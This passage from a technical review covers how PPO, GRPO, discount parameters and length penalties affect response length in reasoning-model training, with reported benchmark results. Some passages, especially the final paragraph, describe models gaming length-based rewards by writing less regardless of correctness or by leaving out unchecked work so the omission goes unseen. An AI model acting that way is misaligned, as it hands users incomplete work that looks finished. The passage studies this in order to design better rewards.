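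Errors in the value model can also shorten responses drastically. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples, then trained it using ordinary PPO with λ = 0.95 and no KL penalty. Response length collapsed, and the model solved only 5.6% of AIME problems. The researchers traced the collapse to their value model, which they had initialized from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones, and this inflated the advantages of early tokens. When they trained the value model on responses from the starting policy before starting PPO, the collapse disappeared, even though there was still no KL penalty.

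They also used separate values of λ for the policy and value networks. With λ fixed at 1 for the value network, AIME accuracy was 41.3% with a policy λ of 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. This conflicts with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which favored a λ of 1. One possible reason is that a λ of 1 makes the advantages noisier, which would do less harm with Open-Reasoner-Zero's very large batches.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(αL) for a response of L tokens. With α = 0.4, λ is 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens and 0.99975 for 10,000, and in both cases the final score has a weight of about 0.08 at the first token. In the paper's experiments, training with a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but validation scores later fell. Training with λ = 1 avoided this decline but was slower. The adaptive λ gave the best compromise.

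### Does PPO lengthen wrong answers?

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO's loss favors longer responses when answers are wrong and shorter ones when they are right, even with γ = 1. On this view, responses grow because the model often fails, and any gain in accuracy from the extra text is accidental, though training then reinforces it.

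The derivation considers a response of T tokens with a single reward r at the end. It assumes that the value model's prediction changes by at most a small amount ε from one token to the next. The only large change is then the last one, R, which is the reward r minus the value model's last prediction.

R enters the advantage of the last token with weight 1, the token before it with weight λ, the one before that with λ², and so on. Over a long response these weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95. PPO code usually averages the loss over the response, and the loss has the opposite sign to the advantage, so

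average loss ≈ −R / [T · (1 − λ)]

With R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000 tokens. For correct answers the signs reverse, and the shortest response has the lowest loss. The small changes in between add an error of up to ε/(1 − λ), so the main term is sure to dominate only if ε is smaller than |R|/T, which is a demanding condition for a response of 10,000 tokens.

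The formula depends on both λ and the averaging. The table gives its main term for each combination, omitting constant factors in the last row.

| How the code combines token losses | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by the response's length | −20R/T | −R |
| Divides by a constant | −20R | −R · T |

A longer wrong answer has a smaller loss only when λ is below 1 and the code averages over each response (the top left cell). If λ = 1 and the code divides by a constant instead, the loss grows with the length of the wrong answer.

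However, the loss value is a poor guide to what training does. PPO samples responses and then changes the probabilities of their tokens, rather than picking the response length that minimizes the loss, so its effect depends on the weight on each token. In the top right cell, for example, the loss is the same at every length, but the code still has the length bias that GRPO's divisor causes.

The argument also works without the averaging. Suppose the model always fails a problem, the reward for failing is −0.5, and the value model predicts −0.4 throughout. Stopping has an advantage of −0.1. Writing "Wait" and failing 1,000 tokens later has an advantage of almost zero, because λ = 0.95 discounts the −0.1 error at the end to almost nothing over that distance. Training then shifts probability from stopping to continuing, whichever divisor the code uses. At λ = 1, "Wait" also has an advantage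 of −0.1, so the preference disappears.

This effect lasts only while the value model's predictions for failing responses are too high. Once it predicts −0.5 for them, R is zero. Fatemi and colleagues expect some overestimation to remain, because the value model's predictions start near zero and a penalty keeps each version close to the previous one.

Open-Reasoner-Zero trained with λ = 1, so neither the formula nor this version explains why its responses grew. Its stable training is also evidence against Fatemi and colleagues' claim that λ below 1 is critical for robustness.

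### Training on unsolvable and solvable problems

To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved in many attempts. The reward was a constant −0.5. Responses grew longer while the loss fell. This shows that responses can grow without any successes to reinforce, which the difficulty explanation alone would not predict. The falling loss is weaker evidence, because the formula lowers the loss whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause.

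GRPO behaved differently on the same four problems. With all rewards equal, only the KL term remained in the loss. Fatemi and colleagues report that the model quickly converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, although their plot shows the minimum response length rather than the average. They suggest that shorter responses have a lower KL penalty.

That explanation is doubtful. The reference model normally writes thousands of tokens, so shrinking responses to 80 tokens would move the policy away from it. A KL term in the loss also barely penalizes length. Numerical noise may have started the collapse, since optimizers such as AdamW can turn very small gradients into full-sized updates.

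Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four AIME problems that the model could sometimes solve, with average success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16% before training. On all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. The starting model already wrote very long responses, so these runs provide little evidence about a base model that begins with short ones.

Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose training in two phases. The first uses hard problems and may lengthen responses. The second uses a few problems that the model sometimes solves, so that correct answers dominate, which shortens responses. They treated DeepSeek's distilled models as having finished the first phase and ran the second with PPO on only eight problems from MATH. The table shows the results before and after this training.

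| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Responses used half as many tokens without any length penalty. The paper describes accuracy as maintained or improved, and the averages rose slightly, but only because of the science and engineering questions in MMLU-STEM. All six mathematics scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points, though that may be acceptable given the shorter responses.

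### Responses that reach the output limit

Developers usually score a response that reaches the output limit as wrong. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives such responses −1, a lower score than a wrong answer receives. The model then does better to guess before the limit than to keep working until it reaches it.

Punishing truncated responses discourages long reasoning even when it is sound. Suppose one approach to a problem would succeed 70% of the time but needs 25,000 tokens, and another succeeds 40% of the time in 10,000. Under a limit of 20,480 tokens, the first approach is always cut off before it finishes, so training moves the policy toward the second. *DAPO* describes these punishments as noise in the reward, because a response receives the same penalty whether its reasoning was bad or merely long.

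The first remedy tried in DAPO was to leave truncated responses out of the loss, which made training more stable. This removes the pressure against long reasoning, but a response that repeats itself until it reaches the output limit is not penalized either.

They then added a graded penalty. For a response of |y| tokens, it is

- 0 up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − |y|) / 4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens
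- −1 beyond that

The penalty is added to the score for correctness. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the interval, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length scores −1 − 0.5 = −1.5.

Within the interval, each extra token lowers the reward by about 0.00024, roughly five times the reduction in the earlier example of KL in the reward at β = 0.001. The average DAPO response was well below the interval, so the length penalty probably affected mainly the longest responses. The paper plots accuracy and entropy before and after it changed how overlong responses are handled, but it doesn't plot length, so the effect on average length is unknown.

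The jump in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length and *Ring-Zero*'s comparison of two limits suggest that the output limit also matters. Comparing two runs with the same β but different limits, or different rules for truncated responses, is therefore a poor test of the KL penalty.

### Length penalties as an alternative to the KL penalty

A developer who wants shorter responses can penalize length directly instead of relying on a KL penalty. The simplest method subtracts an amount proportional to length from the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, show that the model can then raise its reward by writing less, whether or not it answers correctly. GRPO makes the problem worse. If every response to a hard question is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns those differences into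 full-sized advantages. In their tests, rapid shortening dominated training at every penalty strength, and task performance suffered.

Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward instead:

new reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

With α = 0.33 and a group average of 4,000 tokens, a correct response earns a reward of 0.86 at 2,000 tokens, 0.75 at 4,000 and 0.60 at 8,000. A wrong response earns 0 at any length, so giving up early brings no benefit. Comparing each response's length with its own group's average also allows longer responses to questions that need them.

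Discounting shares the first of these advantages. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small per-token length penalty as equivalent to discounting, but their approximation counts only the length of successful responses. The actual penalty also applies to failed responses, and Fatemi and colleagues warn that it can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 steps:

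| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cutoff at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cutoff at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Penalty based on standard deviations | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed cutoffs did little harm on MATH-500 but removed reasoning that the model needed for AIME. The fourth method does its harm on easy questions instead. It penalizes correct responses according to how many standard deviations they are above the group's average length. Lengths hardly vary on easy questions, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess, and the model learned to skip necessary steps. When asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, it wrote one line of reasoning and gave the wrong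 answer.

These mathematics runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment on chat, Li and colleagues used a learned reward model and a KL penalty of β = 0.001 throughout, the same strength DeepSeek used. Despite this penalty, Qwen3-8B's responses on one benchmark doubled under plain GRPO, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the addition of GR³, which penalizes length, they stayed at 1,178 tokens, and the score was slightly higher (92.8 against 90.6). Learned rewards often favor long text, so the pressure toward length was probably stronger than with a verifiable reward.

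A larger KL coefficient β might have limited response length, but only by restraining every other change to the model as well. A KL penalty also discourages shortening if the reference model writes long answers, whereas a length penalty favors short answers regardless.

When Ayoub and colleagues discounted every token rather than only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes dropped required formatting tags or left zeros off large numbers. A correctness check catches such omissions in mathematics, but on tasks where the check covers only part of the work, a model could save tokens by leaving out the rest, and neither the reward nor the length curve would show that anything was missing.
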